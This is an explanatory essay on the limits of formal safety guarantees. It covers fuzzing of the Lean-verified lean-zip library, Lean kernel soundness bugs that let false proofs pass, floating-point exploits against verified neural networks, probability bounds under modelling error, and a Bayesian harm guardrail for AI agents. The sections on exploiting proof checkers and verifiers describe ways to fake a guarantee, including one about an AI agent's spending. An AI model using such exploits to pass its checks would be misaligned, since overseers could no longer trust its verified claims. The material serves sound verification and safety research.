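Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, in Lean, which is also a programming language. They also proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a tester had a Claude agent test lean-zip in April 2026. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't assume the code was flawless and give up early. The agent launched 16 *fuzzers*, programs that repeatedly run software on altered inputs, and over about 19 hours they ran the code 105,823,818 times.

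They found no memory errors in the verified code. They did find two problems elsewhere, both of which a 156-byte ZIP file can trigger.

A ZIP file's header records the size of its contents, and even a tiny file can have a header that lists several exabytes. The part of lean-zip that reads headers passed this number on unchecked, and the program crashed trying to allocate more memory than the machine had. Nobody had proved anything about that part. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file.

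The other problem was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*. But a 64-bit counter wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program then reads the file into those bytes and the memory after them. This is a buffer overflow, a classic way for attackers to take over a program, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

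The tester considers the verified code's clean result the more remarkable finding, and 105 million runs is a serious attempt. Lean partly explains this result, since it prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs. The main theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send other files.

An earlier study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, had a similar outcome. Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers in 2011 and found more than 325 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues counted 11 of these in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. According to kirancodes.me, CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end, and none were in the optimisation passes that the proof covered.

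People can also disagree about which parts of a system are verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' partly verified cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. Although this account comes from one side of the dispute, someone choosing a library because it is "verified" would want to know which files have been verified.

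### Bugs in the proof checker

Lean's *kernel* is the fairly small program that makes the final check on every proof. People and AI systems can search for proofs by any method they like, because only the kernel has to be right. But if it accepts a contradiction, any statement can be proved, including "this AI agent never overspends". Logicians call such a flaw a *soundness bug*. According to *Lean4Lean*, a project that verifies Lean's checker in Lean itself, nobody ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. In 2026, when AI systems were searching for these bugs, several were found within weeks.

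In a simple example from January, Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, used unsafe code to give Lean a "natural number" equal to −4,294,967,296. Natural numbers can't be negative, and Lean's arithmetic treated this one as neither at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor greater than it. From that contradiction, Hanson "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The bug that drew the most attention involved the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that the kernel accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the bug to the way the kernel rewrites certain definitions before checking them. The rewriting could drop parts of a definition, and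 the kernel never checked those parts, so they could contain a meaningless expression. Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on July 28. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and the repaired release is dated the same day (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. nanoda checked the spot that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression hidden there. Its maintainers had fixed that bug a week before, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

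The release notes for July and August, in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), describe other soundness bugs with quite different requirements:

| Date of release with the fix | What a false proof needed | What was not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | A hostile program running in the same process as the kernel | Lean's recommended procedure for suspect proofs |
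| July 28 (Collatz) | A malformed definition sent straight to the kernel | An up-to-date nanoda |
| August 21 | Comparisons in an order that made the kernel's stored results inconsistent | nanoda |
| August 21 | A malformed expression that slipped past one of the kernel's tests | Probably lean4lean; nanoda accepted it |
| August 21 | At least 18 GB of free memory, to overflow a counter and corrupt the kernel's memory | nanoda |

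Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes another flaw, outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. If someone asks for one character at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire text. A proof that used both could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Here the logical definition is the model and the compiled code is the deployed system. Lean allows a proof to combine the two only if it adopts an extra axiom that trusts the compiler, and anyone who lists the proof's axioms will see it. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days.

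These false proofs don't cast doubt on ordinary checked mathematics, because a person or an AI system built them on purpose, with tricks that a mathematician has no reason to use. In the Collatz case, the part of Lean that people normally use to write definitions catches the bad expression before it reaches the kernel. A proof written in good faith should pass again when rechecked with a repaired kernel. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, recommends that organisations using Lean for security-critical work recheck their proofs this way.

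The prover may also be hostile. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest from malicious proofs and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. The proofs that an AI agent must attach to every payment in Ciliberto and colleagues' framework belong in that group too.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that a second checker would help. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and nanoda had just accepted a false proof too. Three weeks later, a near-counterexample appeared. OpenAI's internal AI systems had found the August bug in the kernel's stored comparisons, and nanoda rejected both false proofs built on it. Paulson's remark may still be literally true, because nanoda didn't discover the bug, but a user who had run both checkers would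 have been safe.

Independence matters more than the number of checkers. lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because its code for those definitions was ported from the official kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean has shipped with four additional kernels since October. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming that a standard set theory is consistent. Bugs in the compiler or runtime could still undermine that kernel, so there is also a Rust translation, which uses a different compiler and runtime. A false proof would probably have to exploit two unrelated flaws to get past both versions.

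### Networks that run in a different arithmetic

Neural networks have a version of this problem in every sum they compute. The usual property to prove is *robustness*, which means that if a network classifies an image as a 7, it should do the same for every image that differs from it by at most ε at each pixel. Write *m*(*x*) for the score of "7" on image *x* minus the best score of any other digit. A verifier tries to prove that *m*(*x*) > 0 for every *x* in that range.

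The proof treats *m* as a function of real numbers. Computers normally run networks in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. The common 32-bit format can store 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218 but nothing in between. So if a computer works out

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

from left to right in this format, the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the answer is 0. On paper or in the 64-bit format it is 1. The order matters too, since 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1 in either format.

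Suppose that one neuron computes this sum and the rest of the network uses it as a switch, working normally when the sum is 1 and picking a wrong label when it is 0. In exact arithmetic the sum is always 1, so a verifier that uses exact arithmetic can prove the network robust. On a 32-bit system, the same network mislabels nearly every input.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built such networks from a small one that reads handwritten digits. One was 98.11 percent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent accurate in 32-bit. Others had switches that responded to the order of additions, which depends on the hardware, the software and the number of images in a batch. With the same software and the same type of graphics processor, one of these was 0.11 percent accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent accurate when it processed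 ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues then tried ten configurations of well-known verifiers. All ten missed the precision switch and the hardest of three order switches. All ten caught the easiest order switch, and four caught the middle one, which they attribute to luck because those methods don't guarantee it. Missing the hardest order switch is less alarming than it sounds, because that switch never flipped in any of the eight environments they tested, though nothing rules out an environment where it would. More careful arithmetic inside the verifier wouldn't help, because it would only give a more exact proof about a network that differs from the deployed one.

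Those networks were sabotaged, but Jia and Rinard (2020) had already shown in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can also fool ordinary ones. They took an image that a verifier had certified and dimmed it until the verifier could only just certify it. Somewhere within the allowed range of changes to the image, the correct label then scored barely higher than another label. They made tiny random changes to an image near that point, looking for one that the network would misclassify because of rounding errors. They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of doing the network's arithmetic, and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases.

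Jia and Rinard first adjusted each image until it was close to the limit of what could be certified, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of all certified images are unsafe. An attacker could make the same adjustment, though. The failure rate depended heavily on the choice of arithmetic. A fast method with larger rounding errors failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the most reliable method failed in 8.

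Proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and promising it only for 0.09999 leaves a margin for rounding error, but the margin is reliable only with a proved limit on the rounding error of the particular implementation. Jia and Rinard reject this remedy because a network can magnify a rounding error by any factor and nobody has shown that the margin is wide enough. If the computer always adds in the same known order, a verifier can follow that order and bound the result correctly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes efforts to verify the program that runs the network, usually written in C, instead of the formula behind it. Another option is to restrict the network to coarse steps, so that rounding its output removes any error. Most of these proofs hold for only one implementation, so a faster chip or a new way of multiplying can require a new proof.

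### Why the failures are at the boundary

Fonseca and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for their findings. Verified code can violate a proved property only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that hides it, whereas in unverified code a single mistake is enough. The explanation also fits their finding no bugs in the shim layer of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems.

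Three prototypes, one compression library attacked over a weekend, and one compiler are too small a sample to give failure rates, and the number of bugs the searches missed is unknown. But the explanation doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it suggests where to test once a proof is done. In a distributed system, that is a few hundred lines of code. In a neural network, testing can't be limited to a small part of the system, because any addition can give a different result from the one in the proof. Anyone relying on the proof has to verify the actual arithmetic or show that all the differences together are too small to matter.

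## How much can a small modelling error change the probability of harm?

To show that a deployed system differs too little from its idealized model to matter, we have to measure the difference, and some measures limit the probability of rare harms far more tightly than others. Suppose the holiday assistant's programmers replace their absolute proof with a probabilistic one, which shows that in the model, a booking takes the family over its limit with probability one in a million. If P gives the model's probabilities and Q gives the deployed system's, then P(harm) = 0.000001. How large can Q(harm) be if Q is close to P?

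### Four measures of closeness

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Harm is an event, so if the distance is at most 0.01,

Q(harm) ≤ P(harm) + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or just over 1 percent. This can really happen. Say one booking in a hundred goes through a provider that charges twice and pushes the family over its limit, while the rest behave exactly as in the model. The distance is then at most 0.01, but the risk is ten thousand times what the programmers proved.

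*KL divergence*, written KL(Q‖P), is the average under Q of the logarithm of Q/P. Merging outcomes into groups can never increase it, so we can merge them all into "harm" and "no harm". With *p* for P(harm) and *q* for Q(harm), this gives

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

If the right-hand side is 0.01, the largest possible *q* is about 0.0016, or one in 636. A limit of 0.01 on the reverse divergence, KL(P‖Q), which averages under P, would let *q* rise to almost 1 percent, because harmful outcomes hardly affect that average.

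*Chi-square divergence* is the average under P of (Q/P − 1)². Let *h* be 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Then Q(harm) − P(harm) is the covariance, under P, of *h* and the ratio Q/P. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so

Q(harm) − P(harm) ≤ √0.01 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) ≈ 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.

That allows about one in 10,000.

The *likelihood ratio* of an outcome is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. If this ratio is at most three for every harmful outcome, adding up those outcomes gives Q(harm) ≤ 3P(harm). So if P(harm) is one in a million, Q(harm) is at most three in a million.

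The same four limits give quite different results for other values of P(harm):

| Limit on the error | Largest Q(harm) if P(harm) is 1 in a million | If it is 1 in 100 million | If it is 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 51% |
| KL(Q‖P) 0.01 | 1 in 636 | about 1 in 1,050 | 57% |
| Chi-square 0.01 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | 55% |
| Likelihood ratio 3 | 3 in a million | 3 in 100 million | 100% |

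A total variation distance of 0.01 and a KL divergence of 0.01 represent different amounts of error. The KL limit is looser for an event with even odds. It is more than six times tighter for the rare event, because the logarithm adds a large term to the divergence when Q makes an outcome vastly more likely than P does.

Programmers who lower the proven bound on the model's probability of harm from one in a million to one in 100 million gain almost nothing if they know only the total variation distance or KL divergence between the model and the deployed system. They would do better to make the model more accurate. If they have a limit on the likelihood ratio, the bound for the deployed system also falls a hundredfold.

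The first three measures combine the differences over all outcomes. Harmful outcomes are such a small part of P that Q can make them 10,000, 1,600 or 100 times as likely, depending on the measure, before the total reaches 0.01. A small total therefore limits the relative change in the probability of common events, but a guarantee about a rare event needs a limit on the ratio of Q to P, at least for the harmful outcomes.

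*Rényi divergence* provides measures between KL divergence and the largest ratio Q/P. Its order is adjustable, and higher orders give more weight to the outcomes where Q/P is largest. Order 1 corresponds to KL divergence, order 2 to chi-square, and the limit of infinite order to the largest ratio. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) develops bounds of this kind for rare events, because earlier results were suited to ordinary probabilities. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018), Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues use the same idea to bound how strongly a rare event's probability depends on a model's parameters. They found relatively little earlier work on this question.

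A limit on the ratio is a strong requirement. If the deployed system can cause a harm to which the model gives probability zero, such as the membership scheme that nobody thought of, then the ratio, KL(Q‖P) and the chi-square divergence are all infinite, and only total variation stays finite. Data are also of limited help because harmful outcomes rarely appear in them.

Absolute proofs are more robust to modelling error. If P(harm) is exactly zero, any finite limit on the ratio makes Q(harm) zero too. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, provided the deployed system does nothing that the model rules out. Ciliberto and colleagues call this condition coverage.

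### The worst case within a KL ball

The KL bound is a special case of a result about decisions. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, start with the usual rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under the model P. They then let an opponent replace P with any Q in a "ball" of radius *C* around it, meaning any Q for which KL(Q‖P) is at most *C*, and ask how high the opponent can push the expected loss. An older rule by Abraham Wald lets the opponent pick any outcome at all, which Watson and Holmes consider far too pessimistic for practical use.

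The opponent's best choice has a simple form. If *L*(*x*) is the loss in outcome *x*, it is

Q(*x*) = P(*x*) · exp(λ*L*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where λ grows with the radius and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Costly outcomes become more likely, exponentially so in their cost. If the loss is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the opponent multiplies the odds of harm by exp(λ). For a radius of 0.01 that factor is about 1,570, which gives one in 636 again.

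Watson and Holmes also show that as λ rises from zero, the worst expected loss at first grows at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. Two actions with the same expected loss can therefore differ in how much a wrong model can raise that loss. In a fictitious example, a health service chooses between funding a vaccine and leaving patients to see their doctors when they fall ill. Without the vaccine, the expected loss is slightly lower but the losses are more spread out, and the vaccine becomes the better choice even with a very small ball.

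For very rare harms, though, the variance is a poor guide. In the booking example, extrapolating from the variance gives an increase of about 0.00014 in the probability of harm, but the opponent can actually add eleven times as much.

Their main application is breast cancer screening. A schedule sets the age at the first screen and the interval between screens. Each screen adds 0.001 to the loss, and each cancer that screening fails to catch adds 1. Among the schedules they compared, the best one under the model starts at age 59 and repeats every 15 months. A small change to the model is enough to make a schedule starting at 55 better, but the schedules have such similar expected losses that choosing the wrong one adds little. The loss is fairly stable even though the choice of schedule is fragile. A safety case mostly needs the loss to be stable, since a limit on harm can hold even if some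 other design would have been slightly better.

All of this depends on the radius, and Watson and Holmes call the choice of radius an open problem. They discuss a proposal from the economists Hansen and Sargent to include every distribution that the available data could not reliably distinguish from the model. A published reply, *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016), attributes the difficulty partly to KL balls being "rather abstract objects" and suggests that people can only set the radius case by case. That seems right, so a developer who reports a worst case "within a KL ball of 0.01" should explain why they chose 0.01.

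### Errors over many steps

An AI agent may take thousands of actions in a run, each starting from the state the previous ones produced. Suppose that from any state, the idealized model's distribution over next states is within a total variation distance ε of the deployed system's. How far apart can the two distributions be after *H* steps?

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, answer this by tracking the *overlap* between the two distributions. To compute it, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and add them up. The result equals 1 minus the total variation distance. At the start the overlap is 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of it. After *H* steps, the overlap is therefore at least (1 − ε)ᴴ, and the distance is at most

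1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ.

With an ε of 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, the bound on the distance is 63 percent. If the proved risk is one in a million per run, we then know only that the real risk is below about 63 percent. This limit covers harm at any point in the run if the state includes a record of whether harm has occurred. To keep the distance below 1 percent over the same run, ε would have to be about one in a million.

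Likelihood ratios multiply from step to step. If no next state is more than 1.0001 times as likely in reality as in the model, the ratio for a whole run of 10,000 steps is at most 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.72. A proved risk of one in a million then becomes at most 2.72 in a million. A ratio of 3 was harmless for a single booking, but if it can occur at every step, the bound exceeds 1 after 13 steps and no longer rules anything out.

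Reinforcement learning has a standard result about this, the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It concerns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, which earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A reward *t* steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The policy's *value* V is its expected total reward. It can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), a number that also serves as the effective length of the run. If the model's transition probabilities are within ε of the real ones and its expected rewards within ε_R, then

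|V(real) − V(model)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

The second term has a square because a wrong transition can occur at any step and can affect all the rewards that follow it. Doubling the effective length of a run therefore roughly quadruples this term. A wrong reward affects only its own step, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats reward errors as much less severe than transition errors.

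Let the reward be 1 for each step on which the system stays safe. With γ = 0.9999, the highest possible value is 10,000. If ε is 0.001 and the rewards are exact, the lemma allows an error of 99,990, ten times more than any error could be. The usual proof counts a fresh loss of probability at every step, even after all of it has gone. Lobel and Parr's overlap argument avoids this and gives

|V(real) − V(model)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

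which comes to 9,091 here.

That is still nearly the whole range, and no better bound is possible without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr prove this with two tiny systems. In one, a good state lasts forever. In the other, the good state changes to a permanent bad state with probability ε at each step, and this system reaches the bound exactly.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how people train the model, not from better analysis. One way to improve the model is to concentrate on the states the policy reaches. In a version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), ε is an average over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the model, so errors elsewhere do not count toward ε. A new policy may spend its time in states where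 the model is inaccurate, so this version has to be applied again whenever the policy changes, as it does continually in an AI system that keeps learning after deployment.

### When errors stop accumulating

In Lobel and Parr's example, nothing brings the system back from the bad state, but many real systems correct themselves. Suppose a model of a car leaves out a crosswind that pushes the car 2 centimetres sideways every second. Without correction, the car is 2 metres off course after 100 seconds. If the steering removes half of the deviation each second, the car is never more than 4 centimetres off course, however long it drives.

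In general, let *e*ₜ be the deviation after *t* steps. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by at most *K* and adds at most *d*:

*e*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *K**e*ₜ + *d*.

If *K* is below 1, the system is *contracting*, and a deviation that starts at zero never exceeds *d*/(1 − *K*). If *K* is 1, the bound grows linearly with time, and if *K* is above 1, it grows exponentially. Some systems contract by themselves, like a pendulum coming to rest. Others need feedback, such as steering, to get *K* below 1. Control engineers also design feedback that works for a set of possible models.

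The same formula applies to probabilities. If each step shrinks any difference between two distributions to at most 90 percent of its size, and the model adds an error of 0.0001 per step, the total variation distance never exceeds 0.001. That is far below 63 percent, but it applies only to the state at one given moment, while a safety proof usually has to cover harm at any moment. Because some harm is irreversible, such as a car going over a cliff, the chance that it has happened can keep growing even while the distance at each moment stays small.

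Feedback is therefore most useful when it keeps the system well away from harm. A car that strays by at most 4 centimetres is safe in a lane with half a metre to spare, and showing this requires no probabilities. This holds only if the steering responds to the car's actual position, not the position the model predicts, and the wind is no stronger than the steering can handle. Feedback can also limit the error in the holiday ledger. If each payment carries an unrecorded fee of 2 euros, the ledger is off by 200 euros after 100 payments, but if the software corrects it against the bank statement after every ten payments, the error never exceeds 20 euros.

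### Small errors in the form of the equations

Some systems magnify small differences, and philosophers of science disagree about how much trouble this causes for imperfect models. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use the example of fish in a pond. Let *r* be the number of fish as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. An apprentice models the change from one week to the next by

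*r*ₜ₊₁ = 4*r*ₜ(1 − *r*ₜ).

The true equation has a slightly different form from the apprentice's model, but their predictions for the next week never differ by more than 0.005. Where they differ most, the model predicts 0.50031 and the true equation gives 0.49531.

The apprentice doesn't know the exact number of fish, so he starts with a distribution of 1,024 possible values and calculates how each one changes. After two and four weeks, his probabilities overlap fairly well with those from the true equation. After eight weeks, they hardly overlap. Frigg and colleagues repeated this from 2,048 starting distributions, and the apprentice's eight-week probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases.

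Under the apprentice's equation, small differences double each week on average, so *K* is about 2. After eight doublings, an error of 0.005 exceeds the entire range of *r*. The total variation bound doesn't help either, because the two equations predict different exact values from the same starting point. This makes the distance 1, the maximum, after a single step, even if the predictions differ by only a few fish.

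In a sequel, the apprentice opens a casino and offers odds on the state of the pond four weeks ahead, when his forecasts still look good. Nine gamblers who know no more than he does each bet a tenth of their money every round. One always bets on events that the odds imply are very likely, another on slightly less likely ones, and so on. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times their starting money. Frigg and colleagues reran the casino from 2,048 starting distributions, with a million pounds in capital, and it never lasted more than 40 rounds.

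No gambler made money once the apprentice stopped offering long odds and treated every event as having a probability of at least 0.2. A total variation bound limits safety claims in a similar way. If the distance between the model and the deployed system may be as large as 0.01, nobody should quote a risk below 1 percent, whatever the proof establishes inside the model.

Frigg and colleagues call this sensitivity to the form of the equations the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to the starting point. They think the hawkmoth effect is worse, because one can deal with an uncertain starting point by giving probabilities, but those probabilities are misleading if the equations are wrong. They argue that the effect is probably common because many nonlinear systems are not *structurally stable*, meaning that a slight change to the equations can change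 the system's behaviour by more than a little. They admit that nobody has rigorously proved that a lack of structural stability leads to misleading probabilities, but they still want anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction to show first that it is structurally stable.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), accept that structural error sometimes ruins a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but they question how common this is. A lack of structural stability means only that *some* slight change to the equations has a large effect, and the modeller's particular mistake may not be such a change. They also consider the largest error in a single step a poor measure of how close two models are. They conclude that people have to judge each model separately.

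Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail, and they restate the claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits how well the model can forecast probabilities. Part of the trouble is that, as *Climate modelling and structural stability* points out, people use "hawkmoth effect" rather loosely for the combined impact of structural error and a lack of structural stability.

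The critics seem right about the general claim, since one pond can't show that most nonlinear models fail like this, and the mathematics doesn't show it either. But the pond example does refute the assumption that a model with tiny one-step errors will forecast well. How common the effect is doesn't matter much in a safety case, because the developer has to provide the evidence. A developer whose argument relies on forecasting many steps ahead needs a reason to think that their system doesn't magnify the specific error in their model.

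Some safety proofs don't rely on such forecasts. If *r* starts between 0 and 1, both equations keep it there forever. A proof that the fish never exceed the pond's capacity therefore holds for the true equation as well as the apprentice's, even though he can't predict how many fish there will be in eight weeks.

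## Do guarantees survive when the AI's own hypotheses leave out the truth?

The apprentice at the pond had a single wrong equation, but an AI system that learns usually weighs many hypotheses at once and shifts its confidence between them as data arrive. Enough data can lead it to the right hypothesis only if that hypothesis is on its list. The assumption that it is on the list is called *realizability*, and some of the best-known theorems about safe AI beliefs depend on it.

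The learner in these theorems is usually Bayesian. It starts with a *prior* probability for each hypothesis. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the observation's probability under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. These updated probabilities are the *posterior*.

### What the learner settles on

Suppose 99 percent of the holiday assistant's bookings each have a 0.001 probability of pushing the family over its limit. The other 1 percent go through a provider that often charges twice, and for these the probability is 0.5. The assistant sees which bookings went over, but each of its hypotheses gives every booking the same probability *c*, so none of the hypotheses is true.

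The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599,

and the assistant settles on this value. After a million bookings, its 95 percent interval for *c* runs from about 0.58 to 0.61 percent. That is an excellent estimate of the average, but a booking through the faulty provider is more than 80 times as risky. If the assistant blocks any booking with an estimated risk above 1 percent, it will block none, although the faulty provider causes about five sixths of the harm. Another million bookings would only make the interval narrower.

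Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation of where such a learner ends up. Let *g* be the true distribution and *f* a hypothesis. As data accumulate, the average log-probability that *f* gives to each observation approaches

E[log *f*] = E[log *g*] − KL(*g*‖*f*).

The first term on the right is the same for every hypothesis, so the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth fits best. The notes cite a 1982 paper by Halbert White for the exact conditions. For a Bayesian learner, the odds between two hypotheses grow exponentially with the number of observations. In the example, the KL divergences for rates of 0.599 percent and 1 percent differ by only 0.00095 per booking. If the two rates start out equally likely, the odds after 10,000 bookings are typically about 13,000 to one.

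At the best value of *c*, the remaining KL divergence averages 0.022 per booking. It is 1.87 for bookings through the faulty provider, but those bookings are too rare to raise the average much.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this result for a finite list of hypotheses. If one of them is strictly the closest to the truth and has positive prior probability, the posterior concentrates on it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a version for much larger families in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) explains that a badly chosen prior does less lasting damage than a misspecified model, because the prior's influence fades with more data, whereas more data generally can't fix the model. In many misspecified models, credible intervals also have the wrong width, so a 95 percent interval does not contain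 the best-fitting value 95 percent of the time.

The learner may also never settle on one hypothesis. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior ends up within a set of hypotheses that can have several members, and that it need not converge to anything within that set. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give an example with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two biased ones. If the biased coins land heads 60 and 40 percent of the time, each head multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, heads or tails typically leads by about 100, which makes the odds about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one in favor of one of the biased coins. The lead changes infinitely often, so the learner keeps switching between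 being practically certain of one wrong coin and being practically certain of the other.

AI agents add another complication because their actions affect which data they see. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study such learners in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*. These learners' actions do not always settle either.

### Even the closest hypothesis can lose

One might still expect a Bayesian learner to find the best hypothesis on its list whenever there is a single best one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found experimentally that it may not, at least for any realistic amount of data. (A shorter journal version followed in 2017.)

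In their simplest experiment, they toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they pick *x* at random between −1 and 1 and set *y* to noise around zero. On tails, they set both *x* and *y* to zero. The learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50, and its only false assumption is that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The flat line *y* = 0 is among its hypotheses, has substantial prior probability and predicts better than the others. Yet after 100 points, the learner favours complicated curves that predict badly. It does very well when trained on only the noisy points, so the bad predictions come from adding points that lie exactly on the flat line.

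This happens because a Bayesian learner predicts with a blend of its hypotheses. Many wiggly curves can agree at zero, where the data are exact, and spread out elsewhere. Their blend imitates the uneven noise that no single hypothesis allows. It therefore gives the data a high probability, even though the individual curves and their average are poor.

In the main experiment, *y* depended on four inputs and the learner could use up to 50 or 100. When its assumption about noise was correct, the extra inputs did no harm. When the assumption was wrong, the learner eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with unlimited inputs it would never recover, but have not proved it. They say they chose the data to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data do the same.

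Their repair is to weaken the effect of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the learner never learns. SafeBayes chooses η by checking how well individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior would have predicted each next observation, rather than how well the blend would have. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4, so 100 observations counted as 40. SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong.

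However, SafeBayes can't add a hypothesis to the list. If the holiday assistant considers only constant rates, any positive η still leads it to 0.6 percent, but more slowly. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a learner that settles on the best-predicting average of its hypotheses rather than on a single hypothesis. That wouldn't help the family either, because for any one booking an average of constant rates is another constant rate.

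### A Bayesian bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues want to build a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action an AI system proposes and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail could serve as the verifier in the guaranteed-safe agenda of Dalrymple and colleagues, using a probability distribution over world models.

The guardrail considers several theories about the world. If one is right but nobody knows which, a majority vote among them could miss a danger that only the right theory predicts. Following the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but then a single implausible theory could block everything. The guardrail therefore has to weigh how much harm a theory predicts against how plausible the theory is.

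Their first theorem covers independent observations from a fixed distribution. For a proposed action, multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts. Let τ′ be the theory with the largest product and τ* the true theory. The theorem states that after enough observations,

P(harm | τ*) ≤ P(harm | τ′).

The proof is short. With enough data, τ* becomes the most plausible theory. From then on,

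P(τ*) · P(harm | τ′) ≥ P(τ′) · P(harm | τ′) ≥ P(τ*) · P(harm | τ*),

where P(τ*) and P(τ′) are posterior probabilities. The first inequality holds because τ* is the most plausible theory, and the second because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ*) gives the result. The theorem does not say how many observations are enough, so a developer can't tell from it when the guardrail becomes reliable.

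An AI agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent. The true theory's posterior probability may therefore never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior. If the prior is *p*, the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ*p* is at most δ. Think of 1 divided by the posterior as a share price that, under the true theory, never rises on average. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, buying the share and selling it once it had grown that much would be profitable on average, which is a contradiction.

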